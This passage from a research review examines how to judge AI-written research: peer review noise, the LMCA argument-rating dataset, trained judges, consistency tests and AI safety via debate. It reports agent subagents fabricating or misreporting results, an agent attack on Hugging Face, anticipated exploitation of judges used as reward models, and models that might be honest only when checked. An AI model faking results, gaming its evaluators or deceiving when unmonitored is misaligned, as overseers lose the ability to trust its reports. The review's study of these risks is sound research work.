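Setting the standard beforehand stops a reviewer from adjusting it to suit a persuasive paper, and spares the reviewer the vague question of whether the paper is good science. In this study, however, GPT-6 Astra graded the papers instead of the scientists, and the best-scoring agent used the same model. Requiring a paper to meet every condition also magnifies small grading errors. With 40 conditions, a grader that wrongly fails 2 per cent of them would reject more than half of all perfect papers. The zero is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, although the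 many specific contradictions with the logs are harder to explain by strict grading.

Those contradictions are a problem for anyone who judges only the finished paper. Even an expert would struggle to notice that an experiment never took place if the paper describes it plausibly. In the shadow evaluations, subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had been told to check their work, caught every case. Kirgis and colleagues could report this because they had read the logs and code. Readers could not have told from Africa and Nguyen's verdicts alone whether the reported experiments were real.

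### Blind peer review

Conferences use a less intensive form of expert review, in which several reviewers grade a paper without knowing who wrote it. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS tested how consistent this process is by having two separate committees judge the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues' summary, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of accept-or-reject decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been run again, and about half of the variation in scores was subjective.

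To see how the first two figures fit together, suppose two committees each accept 20 of the same 80 papers and disagree about 20. Then both accept 10 papers, and each accepts another 10 that the other rejects. Two committees picking 20 papers each at random would both accept only about 5 and disagree about 30. Peer review therefore does better than chance, but a single acceptance is weak evidence of quality.

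Disagreement also puts a lower limit on error. If each paper either deserves acceptance or does not, one committee must be wrong whenever two disagree. In the example, that makes at least 20 mistakes in 160 decisions, or 12.5 per cent. The true figure could be much higher, because this kind of experiment can't detect papers that both committees misjudge. It also doesn't show how many of the mistakes are false acceptances. A committee may also reject a correct paper for being dull, so even a perfect measure of these mistakes would not measure how often incorrect work is accepted.

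Kirgis and colleagues give several reasons why reviewers differ so much. The number of submissions has grown quickly, and conferences match papers to reviewers automatically, so people often review work outside their expertise. NeurIPS tells reviewers to examine the core arguments but does not expect them to verify every line. A reviewer with a few hours and no stake in the question may be unable to tell whether a finding is correct.

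AI-written papers have already passed this kind of review. In 2025, Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist system for blind review at a workshop of ICLR, another machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand. The company Intology reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted for the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. People helped prepare that manuscript and answer the reviewers.

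Such acceptances are hard to interpret without knowing how many papers the developers submitted. Sakana's record of one in three is informative because the team disclosed all three submissions. Generating papers costs little money, so a developer could submit many and announce only the successes. If reviewers accept 10 per cent of a system's unsound papers, and their decisions are independent, a developer who submits 20 such papers has an 88 per cent chance of at least one acceptance.

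Zhang and colleagues describe the same effect on a benchmark of data-science competitions. OpenAI's o1-preview reached the standard for a medal in 16.9 per cent of attempts, and in 34.1 per cent of competitions when it had eight attempts at each. The second figure would have been about 77 per cent if the attempts had been independent, so the model evidently tended to fail repeatedly on the same competitions. Resubmitting a paper may likewise improve its chances less than independent reviews would, if every reviewer spots the same flaw. Estimating false acceptance from published successes still requires the full list of submissions and knowledge of which accepted papers were wrong.

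### Review under volume and time pressure

A careful reviewer would want to read the logs as well as the paper, but there can be too much to read. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examined an earlier shadow-evaluation run in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 worked on the table question. The run produced almost 13 million tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes), 89 per cent of them from 79 subagents. Kapoor and Narayanan report that their team spent more than a hundred hours on the logs of its experiments. Spread over all five runs in the study, that would be at least 20 hours each. At the same rate, the 135 papers in *Into the Unknown* would take 2,700 hours, whereas the AI judge took 63.

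Evaluators already use models to help them. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues note in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that the people who investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face used other agents to find the harmful actions. The investigators acknowledged that this method had its own limitations and biases.

*Transect* is a tool for doing this more safely. It divides a run into labelled phases on a timeline, and a reviewer can trace each label back to the original text. On the earlier run, it showed mostly operational work and manuscript writing, with little sign of sustained hypothesis generation, which a reviewer might not learn from the finished paper.

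Pilditch and colleagues warn that such tools can make matters worse. An analyst has to choose the model, the categories and the unit of text to classify, and different reasonable choices may lead to different findings. The model's answers can also sound overconfident, and mistakes in them can be hard to check. Running the model again, or running several models, shows whether the labels are stable but not whether they are right. A reviewer with too little time may end up accepting a summary instead of a paper, and be no better at catching errors.

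This evidence shows that reviewers are under pressure, but it doesn't measure how that pressure affects their false acceptance rate. In the experiments on persuasion and on training for approval, people accepted wrong answers under time limits of a few minutes, but most participants were not experts in the subject, and the studies did not compare different time limits. A direct test would give specialists the same mix of sound and flawed papers, and vary how many papers each specialist had to review and whether the papers came with AI summaries. Some of the summaries would need to be wrong, because relying on an accurate summary would not make a reviewer's judgment worse.

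### Pooling experts' judgements

The Delphi method is a structured way to gather judgments from several experts. The experts first answer separately and anonymously. A coordinator then circulates a summary of their answers and reasons, and the experts may revise their answers, usually over several rounds. Anonymity is meant to stop junior experts from deferring to senior ones, and sharing reasons lets the whole group learn what one expert noticed.

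That exchange could help reviewers catch many more errors. Suppose five reviewers each have an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing a serious flaw. A majority would reject the paper only if at least three noticed it, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. But there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one notices. If the others recognise the flaw when someone points it out, sharing reasons could raise the detection rate to 83 per cent.

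This is the most favourable case. All five reviewers may miss a flaw that fits an assumption they share. The rounds can also do harm if the coordinator circulates only the average score, because the one reviewer who found the flaw may then move towards the majority. So when a Delphi panel judges research, the coordinator should circulate every specific objection, however few reviewers raised it, and the other reviewers should have to answer it.

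AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that a group called Evals-Consensus used public consultation and a Delphi process to produce guidance on how to construct, document and report AI evaluations. This shows that the Delphi method can bring specialists to an agreed text, which is much of the aim for shared standards, but it is not evidence that a panel would reject more wrong papers. Researchers could test this by giving the same set of papers, some with known flaws, to a Delphi panel and to an equal number of reviewers who simply vote.

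### Would experts catch a good-looking wrong paper?

The shadow evaluations provide very little evidence about how often experts accept bad papers. The experts rejected both of the bad papers they graded, but a reviewer who accepts 78 per cent of bad papers would still reject two in a row about one time in twenty. The experts also had no good agent-written papers to grade, and testing a judge requires both good and bad papers.

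These papers were also easy to reject. They were badly written and too long, and they presented small negative results as important findings. The agents had the conference's review form and used AI reviewers, but their own final reviews still recommended rejection. A paper selected for how well it convinces experts would be a much harder test. It might have clear prose and plausible data but omit one consideration that undermines its conclusion.

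Original authors could help build that test. Research teams often believe an early result for some weeks before they discover that it came from a bug or a confounding factor. They could write up the project as it stood before the discovery, as convincingly as they honestly could have at the time, and give it to specialists elsewhere along with sound papers in the same style. Only the authors would know about the flaw, which, unlike a planted error, would already have deceived competent researchers. The test would still leave out mistakes that nobody has discovered yet.

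## Is an argument easier to judge than a conclusion?

Philosophers who reject each other's conclusions often agree about which objections those conclusions have to answer. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) use this to test judges. They have experts rate individual arguments about questions to which nobody knows the right answer, then measure how closely a model's ratings match the experts'.

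One of their examples is utilitarianism, the theory that the morally right action is the one that does the most good overall. Suppose Alice defends it. Bob might reply that consequences can't be all that matters, because many people think it wrong to push someone in front of a runaway trolley even to save five others. Or he might reply that the theory has problems when the amount of good is infinite. A utilitarian and an opponent can agree that both replies are sensible, that the trolley reply is more central, and that the infinity reply is harder to dispute because it relies less on intuition. They can also agree that the infinity reply is nearly irrelevant if Alice limited her claim to finite cases.

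Cooper and colleagues therefore think an argument is easiest to judge next to the text it responds to, and that it sometimes helps to ask about one quality at a time, such as how central the argument is. They admit this is hard to justify in theory. As evidence, they point out that both sides of a philosophical debate often recognise the same arguments as important, even though philosophers have settled few of their large debates. This matches Carlsmith's observation about how analytic philosophers judge one another's work.

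Their plan also depends on the claim that judging arguments well helps people reach correct conclusions. The only support they offer is the observation that people normally consider arguments in order to reach conclusions.

### A dataset of rated objections

The LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) dataset consists of positions, critiques and ratings. A position is a text that makes or defends a claim, and can be one line or a long essay. A critique is an attempt to refute it. In September 2025 the dataset held 951 rated critiques of 442 positions, with 1,458 ratings. By August 2026 it had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*).

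The positions come from books, blogs, student essays and other sources, and cover ethics, politics, philosophy of mind, decision theory and AI safety. Models wrote about half of the critiques in the 2025 version. The team used models to generate a large number of critiques, had its best model judges rate them, and picked many of those the judges disagreed on most. It also added some that the judges had rated highly, whether or not they were good. The dataset therefore contains many critiques that are hard for models to judge.

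Experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

- **Centrality** is how much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- **Strength** is how far the critique refutes those claims.
- **Correctness** is the share of the critique that is true.
- **Clarity** is how precisely a careful reader can tell what the critique is arguing.
- **Dead weight** is the share of the text that contributes nothing.
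- **Single issue** is whether the critique sticks to one point.
- **Overall** is how good the critique is, all things considered.

The product of centrality and strength measures how much the critique weakens the position. A product of 0.25 means that someone who had found the position convincing should lose a quarter of their confidence in it. Raters often can't tell whether a critique is a weak attack on an important claim or a strong attack on a minor one, but the product should be the same either way. Raters start with this product as the overall rating, then adjust it for insight, errors and clarity.

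Several rules are meant to keep critiques from scoring well just because they sound good. Appealing to authority or stating the same reasons more confidently adds no strength. A complaint that a position "does not justify its claims" normally scores zero unless it identifies a specific flaw. Correctness is a separate rating because a critique can be entirely true and still not weaken the position.

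### A fluent objection that fails

In one position in the dataset, a moral conclusion is supposed to follow from purely factual premises, which many philosophers consider impossible. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique objects to the premise that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. For the argument to work, that premise has to mean, among other things, that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do, which is a moral claim. A weaker critique objects that the premise about what she believes already contains an "ought". This is wrong, because that premise only reports her beliefs, and someone with no moral views could accept it.

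Three experts rated both critiques, and Claude Opus 4 rated the failed one.

| | Failed critique: experts | Failed critique: Claude Opus 4 | Successful critique: experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Strength | 0 to 0.10 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0 to 0.20 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| Dead weight | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Single issue | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
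| Overall | 0 to 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95 to 1.00 |

Like the experts, the model rated the failed critique as clear, concise and aimed at the right target, but it wrongly rated the critique as successful. In its reasoning, it correctly wrote that the premise describes a belief, but then wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content" and labelled this a well-known fallacy.

This was one of Opus 4's largest mistakes on the dataset, but Cooper and colleagues describe the pattern, a wrong verdict reached after very little thought, as fairly typical. Adding worked examples to the prompt helped models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these failures. Turning on the models' built-in reasoning mode made little difference on average, and made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly worse. The team's best guess was that developers train this mode mainly on mathematics and code, and that the skill doesn't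 carry over.

### Do the experts agree with one another?

Emery Cooper rated nearly all the critiques, so a model could do well by learning to agree with her. The ratings are useful as ground truth only if other competent people would give similar ones.

The team compares two sets of ratings with a weighted average of the differences between them, where Δ stands for the size of a difference:

gap = 0.5 Δ(overall) + 0.2 Δ(centrality × strength) + 0.1 Δ(clarity) + 0.1 Δ(correctness) + 0.05 Δ(dead weight) + 0.05 Δ(single issue).

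If the reference rater gives a clarity score below 0.5, only the clarity and overall ratings count, each with a weight of 0.5. In the Aunt Dahlia example, Cooper gave the failed critique 0 for strength, correctness and overall. Opus 4's gap from her ratings is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.73.

Caspar Oesterheld also rated 209 of the critiques, and his average gap from Cooper's first ratings was 0.139. The best model at the time, GPT-5, had a gap of 0.208 on the same critiques. Two other colleagues, who each rated more than 100, had gaps of 0.159 and 0.151, and GPT-5's gap was again about 0.21. The experts agreed with Cooper more than the model did, but their ratings still differed noticeably from Cooper's.

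Four people rated the same 52 critiques, and two more rated some of them, all without seeing each other's ratings at first. They then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their differences, and were told to change a rating only for reasons to do with the argument itself, not because others disagreed. Each person's ratings differed from the group's final average by a mean of 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and 0.058 to 0.069 after it. GPT-5's differed by 0.169. The comparison favours the humans somewhat, because their own ratings went into the average.

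Many of the large early differences arose because raters read a text differently, for example when one noticed a possible meaning that another had missed. Discussion usually resolved these. On three critiques, the raters still disagreed widely at the end. One of these was an objection to the claim that only active interference by other people can make someone unfree. Its argument was that if one person is born without legs and another's legs are removed at birth by their government, it would be odd to call only the second unfree. Cooper gave this critique 0.35 overall, and three colleagues gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. The critique works only if the reader shares that intuition, so rating it comes close to deciding whether the original claim is true.

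The thesis predicts that people with opposite views of a conclusion will still agree about the arguments. Cooper and colleagues report one case where raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was correct largely agreed on how strong the critique was. But one case is weak evidence, and they give no figures for how far the raters agreed on the conclusions. Researchers could easily ask each rater how likely they think each position is to be true, then check whether people rate critiques of their own views more harshly.

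More varied raters would also help. These six had worked together or advised on the project, and people with similar training may make the same mistakes. The paper concedes that other raters might have produced different results. Philosophers who reject the team's views on decision theory or ethics could rate a sample of the same critiques.

Raters may also agree more easily on this dataset than they would on research arguments. The average overall rating is a little over 0.3, and many critiques are plainly bad. Raters found that scores near 0 or 1 usually had clear reasons, but scores between about 0.2 and 0.8 could differ by up to 0.3 without any concrete reason. A serious objection to a serious research proposal will often fall in that middle range.

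### Scoring a judge by its ranking

A model that rates everything a little too high can still be good at telling which of two critiques is better. To measure this, Cooper and colleagues compare pairs of critiques of the same position. Let *r* be the expert's overall rating and *m* the model's, and take two critiques *i* and *j* where the expert prefers *i*, so that *rᵢ* > *rⱼ*. The loss on this pair is

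- 0 if *mᵢ* > *mⱼ*,
- (*rᵢ* − *rⱼ*) / 2 if *mᵢ* = *mⱼ*,
- *rᵢ* − *rⱼ* if *mᵢ* < *mⱼ*.

They average the loss over all pairs for a position, and then over positions. A mistake increases the loss more when the expert saw a large difference. If the expert's ratings were 0.45 and 0.43, reversing their order gives a loss of only 0.02, which is sensible because a difference that small may be noise.

Suppose an expert rates three critiques 1.0, 0.35 and 0, and a model ranks the best one first but swaps the other two. It correctly orders both pairs that include the best critique and loses 0.35 on the remaining pair, so its average loss is 0.35 / 3, or about 0.12. If it had ranked the critique rated 0 above both others, it would have lost 1.0 and 0.35 on two pairs, for an average of 0.45.

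On the 2025 dataset, GPT-5 had a loss of 0.080, while a judge that answered at random had a loss of 0.173. Random answers should lose half of the average difference between two critiques, so a judge that got every comparison wrong would lose about 0.35. GPT-5 therefore got a little under a quarter of the comparisons wrong, weighting each by the difference between its two critiques.

A low ranking loss doesn't guarantee a low false acceptance rate. A model that rated the three critiques 1.0, 0.95 and 0.9 would rank them perfectly, with a loss of zero. But accepting every critique that scored at least 0.9 would mean accepting the worthless one too. To find the false acceptance rate, researchers have to choose a cut-off and count how many bad critiques meet it.

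### Training a judge on the ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, posted in August 2026, gives such a count. The researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model, to imitate the experts' overall ratings. The model answers with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then average the digits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, so a 50% probability on both 7 and 8 gives a rating of 7.5. This takes much less compute than having a model reason at length several times and averaging the results. It also needs only the experts' ratings, whereas training a model's written reasoning would require experts to write out their own.

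The trained model ranked test critiques better than the original did on all five splits of the data into training and test sets. It closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge.

Most of the improvement came from critiques that the experts rated 0.1 or less, meaning nearly worthless. On one of the five test sets, the original model gave a score of 0.9 or more to 29 per cent of these critiques when a model had written them and 10 per cent when a human had. After training, it gave none of them a score that high.

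That test had 58 worthless critiques by models and 42 by people, so even with a result of zero, the true rates could still be as high as about 5 and 7 per cent respectively. The count also doesn't include the good critiques that the trained judge scores at 0.9 or more, though the better ranking shows that the training did more than lower every score.

The difference between 29 and 10 per cent might mean that the fluent, confident style of other models influenced the original model's judgments. It could also come from the dataset, because the team deliberately included model-written critiques that model judges overrated. These were likely to be harder to judge than the human-written ones.

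Style could also explain some of the improvement. Cooper and colleagues warned in 2025 that models wrote a disproportionate share of the weak critiques, while the team's own long critiques were almost always strong. Raters could not see who had written a critique, but it was often obvious. A model could therefore score well by learning to recognise the team's style.

To test this, the researchers reworded the critiques and translated them into Mandarin. The trained model kept its advantage over the original model on the reworded critiques, but in Mandarin it did worse than the original on two of the five test sets. On one test set, the researchers then trained for twelve passes through the data instead of three. The ranking loss fell from 0.076 to 0.053 in English and from 0.084 to 0.055 in Mandarin, so the weak Mandarin results may be partly due to stopping training too early.

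These tests make it unlikely that the model had merely memorised wording. They can't rule out cues that survive rewording, such as length, the order of the points, or the number of examples. A harder test would have the same person write a sound critique and a subtly flawed one of the same position, matched in style and length. The Aunt Dahlia critiques come close to this, because they begin with the same sentence and differ mainly in which premise they attack.

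All these critiques also come from writers who were not trying to fool this judge. The researchers hope to use such judges as reward models, and they expect a model trained against one to find many ways to exploit its weaknesses. They could measure how much this raises the false acceptance rate by regularly having experts rate a sample of that model's highest-scoring arguments.

If someone uses objections to decide whether to accept a paper, believing a worthless one leads them to reject sound work. They accept unsound work when they dismiss a good objection or when nobody has raised it. The trained judge's clearest improvement is therefore in avoiding false rejections. When the argument being judged is itself the research, as with a new threat model, overrating it means accepting unsound work.

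### Consistent answers can still be wrong

Some mistakes can be found without expert ratings. The probability that two claims, A and B, are both true can't be higher than the probability that A is true. In Cooper and colleagues' ACCoRD test (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), one instance of a model estimates the probability of A, and another estimates the probability of A and B together. If the estimates are 30 per cent and 40 per cent respectively, at least one must be wrong, though the test can't show which.

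The dataset has almost 14,000 requirements like this, of 18 types, covering both probabilities and preferences. Models wrote them all, and the team has checked and approved 567 and uses only those for scoring. If a model often contradicts itself on a set of questions, the team takes that as a good reason not to trust its reasoning about them.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence. A physicist in 1880 might have been 95 per cent sure that the aether existed, and 90 per cent sure that it existed and carried light. Those answers are consistent, but the aether does not exist. A model that answered 50 per cent to every question would also pass, because it would never rate A and B together as more likely than A.

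The same limit applies to other kinds of consistency. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measures how often a model uses a concept in the same way when it writes an answer and when it evaluates one. A model that misuses the concept in the same way both times would count as consistent. A judge can use contradictions to reject work, but finding none is not enough reason to accept it.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

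Cooper and colleagues combine three tests into a single score, the Conceptual Reasoning Index. LMCA makes up 60 per cent of the score, ACCoRD 20 per cent, and DTBench the remaining 20 per cent. DTBench is a multiple-choice test on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Its questions concern cases where an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents, such as copies of itself, will do.

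Experts disagree about what to do in many of these cases, so DTBench separates reasoning from opinion. Its score covers only the 407 questions with objectively correct answers and leaves out another 130 about a model's attitudes. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, random guessing would get 40 per cent of the scored questions right. Claude Fable 5 gets 98 per cent, so this part of the index has little room to distinguish the best models.

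For LMCA, the index uses the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100, as Epoch AI explains. Like the ranking loss, this correlation doesn't change if a judge adds the same amount to every score, so it can't provide a false acceptance rate either.

Experts' ratings are noisy, so the team estimates that even a judge with the best possible ratings would score only about 85 on LMCA. With perfect scores on the other two tests, that judge would have an index of 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. Of the models the team had evaluated by 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 73.6 ± 2.1. Leading models' scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and the team loosely estimated that LMCA would start to reach its limit in about a year.

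A model that scored well above 85 on LMCA might have learned the raters' quirks, so progress beyond that point would be hard to interpret. The scores also lack an independent check. Epoch AI takes them from the team's leaderboard, and outsiders have to request access to LMCA. Two of the six people who introduced the index work at Anthropic, which developed the top-scoring model. None of this suggests that the scores are wrong, but it would be useful for another group to repeat the scoring with its own raters.

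The team built these tests to help make models better at this kind of reasoning. *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) objects that being bad at such reasoning is much of the reason today's somewhat misaligned models don't scheme, or deliberately work against their developers.

### From single objections to a research programme

Alignment researchers want to know whether a whole line of work is worth pursuing, and good ratings of individual objections may not be enough to determine that. Few of the rated arguments came from alignment research at first. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, an early announcement of LMCA, reported that AI safety and decision theory made up only a small minority of the data, though the team planned to add more.

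Under the rating rules, raters read a position fairly literally, and an objection gets a high score if it exposes a loophole in a proposed alignment technique, even if the loophole is obvious and easy to patch. This is a fair way to rate the objection, but it doesn't measure how good the technique would be after the patch, which someone deciding whether to fund it would want to know.

A more serious limitation is that a judge can only rate objections that somebody has made. Suppose a flawed proposal has one decisive objection, critics find it 60 per cent of the time, and the judge recognises it 90 per cent of the time. Then the judge catches 54 per cent of such proposals and accepts the other 46 per cent. A perfect judge would still accept 40 per cent, so finding more objections would help more than judging them better. Debate between copies of a model is one way to look for objections. LMCA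 can also measure how well models write critiques. A second model rates each new critique after seeing the experts' ratings of other critiques, but this measure does not yet count towards the index.

The judge also has to combine the objections. Suppose three objections to a research plan each have a centrality and strength that multiply to 0.3, so each one alone should remove 30 per cent of a reader's confidence. If they raise separate problems, the reader should keep 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent, of the original confidence. If they are three versions of the same doubt, the reader should keep 70 per cent. The ratings are the same in both cases, so the judge also needs to know how much the objections overlap.

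*Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a system meant to track such relations. Clay and Caleb Ontiveros have built a working prototype, which so far covers philosophical questions about AI research. It records each argument's premises and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion, and that claim can have its own grounds and objections. The system then builds an overall answer from these pieces, and later inquiries can challenge or extend the record.

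A reviewer could use such a record to see that three objections rest on the same premise, or that a conclusion depends on a step nobody has defended. The prototype can also translate arguments into formal logic and check them with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the premises, but a judge still has to decide whether the premises are true and whether the translation kept the argument's meaning.

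## Does a debate between copies of a model help the judge?

A judge who rates objections needs someone to raise them. In a debate, a second copy of the model raises them and earns a reward for doing it well.

### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two debaters take opposite sides on a question or a proposed action. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and then a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In training, a model plays this zero-sum game against itself and learns from the verdicts.

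Taking turns lets each debater attack what the other said. If one makes a broad claim, the other can ask for the reasons behind it and challenge the weakest. After several rounds, the dispute should come down to one small point that the judge can check. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares this to a two-player game. Someone who plays chess badly may not know which side is winning, but can watch two experts finish the game and see who gets checkmated. The spectator sees only one of millions of possible lines of play, but it is informative because each expert chose the moves that were hardest for the other to answer.

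Honesty is supposed to be the winning strategy because lying is harder than refuting a lie. A debater with a false answer has to defend it against every challenge, while its opponent only has to expose one false statement. If this is right, a model that plays both sides does best by finding the true answer and arguing for it honestly.

Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge working alone can settle questions in the class NP, where a right answer has a proof short enough to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any question in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is a much larger class. But perfect debaters might need an impossible amount of computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes versions of debate in which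 the debater with the correct answer can expect the higher payoff even with limited computing power.

Irving and colleagues first tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple classifier that received only a few pixels, which the debaters chose. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four. The team said that whether debate works in practice would depend on facts about people and the tasks they set.

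### Debating a conceptual claim

Suppose the question is whether a model that is honest when people can check its answers will also be honest when they can't.

Debater A argues that the model is honest even when nobody can check its answers, because training rewarded honest answers to thousands of varied questions and the simplest thing to learn from them was to be honest in general. Debater B argues that training punished only the lies somebody could catch, so the model may have learned to avoid only those. A replies that the model would first have to tell which questions can be checked. B says this is easy, because it's obvious that an arithmetic problem has an answer key and a question about the model's own goals doesn't.

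The judge now has a narrower question to answer, whether the model can tell when people are able to check it. Researchers could test this by having the model sort a mixed list of questions by whether people can check the answers. Without the debate, the judge might not have noticed how much depended on this question.

But if the model sorts the list almost perfectly, A can still argue that knowing the difference doesn't mean acting on it. B can answer that training gave the model no reason to be honest where nobody was checking. The judge then knows what is in dispute but has to guess which of two ways of generalising is more likely, because no further exchange will produce a fact that settles it.

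### A flaw that neither side can find

A debate can also fail when every step has a definite answer. Suppose A defends a false claim with an argument of 100 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither debater can tell which. This is called an obfuscated argument. B may be sure that the conclusion is false, but under the simplest rules B has to pick one step to challenge, and the debate continues on that step alone. B has a 1 per cent chance of picking the flawed step. Otherwise, A defends a true step and the judge accepts the false conclusion.

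For example, suppose A claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into 100 ranges, and claims that each one contains no factor. Only one of these 100 claims is false. Fast tests can show B that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors, so B can know that one of the claims is false but have no practical way to find out which.

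*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the rules so that B no longer has to find the flaw. A, the prover, lists the steps, and B, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. B might give every step 99 per cent. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, which is too low for the judge to accept the conclusion. A can dispute any of B's estimates, but to win it has to show that the estimate is too high or too low, and it can't do this because it doesn't know where the flaw is either. B only needs estimates that A cannot tell apart from the truth with the computing power available.

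The guarantee assumes stability, meaning roughly that a true claim has an argument that survives small errors in the estimates. Long chains of reasoning often don't survive them. If B lowers its estimate for each of 100 sound steps from 99.9 to 99 per cent, the estimated chance that they are all true falls from 90 to 37 per cent. An honest prover would have to find a sturdier argument, and some true claims may not have one.

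### Claims that rest on weighed evidence

Bowkis and colleagues object more generally that debate splits a claim into the parts of a deductive argument, while conclusions about a model's safety usually rest on several pieces of uncertain evidence. They add that existing methods assume one person can give a clear and correct verdict on each part, even though experts may disagree about some of them.

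Suppose a judge starts out undecided about whether a model is honest, and A presents three independent findings that each double the odds that A is right. The odds are now 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. B then shows that one finding is worthless, which lowers the odds to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. One false step would be enough to reject a deductive proof, but A's conclusion is still probably true, so a judge who sides with whoever won the last point would get this wrong. The calculation is harder when the findings share an assumption.

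Mathematical proofs about debate don't remove the need for a reliable judge. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that these proofs treat the human's judgements as correct by definition. They study a related procedure, in which a person checks details of one model's claim, and prove an upper limit on how often the person will accept a false claim, allowing for human mistakes. The limit applies only to claims that are definitely true or false, and using it requires knowing how likely each check is to expose a false claim. If a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements, checking one at random will expose a faulty schedule at least 1 per cent of the time, but nobody can give a comparable figure for an argument about how honesty generalises.

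### The first experiments on people and models

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question the model. The experimenters usually assign the consultant an answer to defend, and half the time they assign the wrong one.

In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer questions about long stories. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues let debaters quote from a story that the judge couldn't see, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues found the same in 2024 when stronger models advised weaker ones, and their human judges were up to 88 per cent accurate. Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weak models as judges on a wider range of tasks. They found that debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone when the judge could see everything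 the debaters saw.

Some of the early benefit therefore probably came from debaters quoting parts of the story that the judge couldn't see. A reviewer usually has the whole text of a conceptual argument, but when reviewing an experiment they may be more like those judges, because an agent's logs can be too long to read.

### Judges who have already made up their minds

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people hold strong views. The judges were 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Experts had already checked the 121 claims against journal articles. GPT-4o played both debaters and the consultant. In the debates, it argued each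 side for three rounds with sources to cite, and judges could question either side. Debate and consultancy had 448 sessions each.

| Judges | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

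Debate ended 10 points ahead of consultancy overall, though among sceptics the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Debate also made judges' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer in 8.6 per cent of debates, compared with 22.9 per cent of consultancies.

In the 230 consultancy sessions where the consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges believed that answer in 39 per cent of sessions at the start and 63 per cent by the end. In debates, the share of judges with the wrong answer fell from 37 to 30 per cent. Most of the difference between the methods therefore comes from wrong consultants misleading judges, and a smaller part from debate helping them.

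When the consultant was right, 84 per cent of judges reached the correct answer, compared with 70 per cent in debates. If judges trusted every consultant equally, a consultant that was right about 70 per cent of the time would lead to the same overall accuracy as debate. Many models are right more often than that on the questions people ask them, so a consultant that is wrong half the time is an easy baseline for debate to beat.

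### Judges who already trust the model

In "open consultancy", a more realistic comparison, the model argues for whichever answer it prefers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used this setup in two studies in *Confirmation bias* and told participants that the model was usually but not always right.

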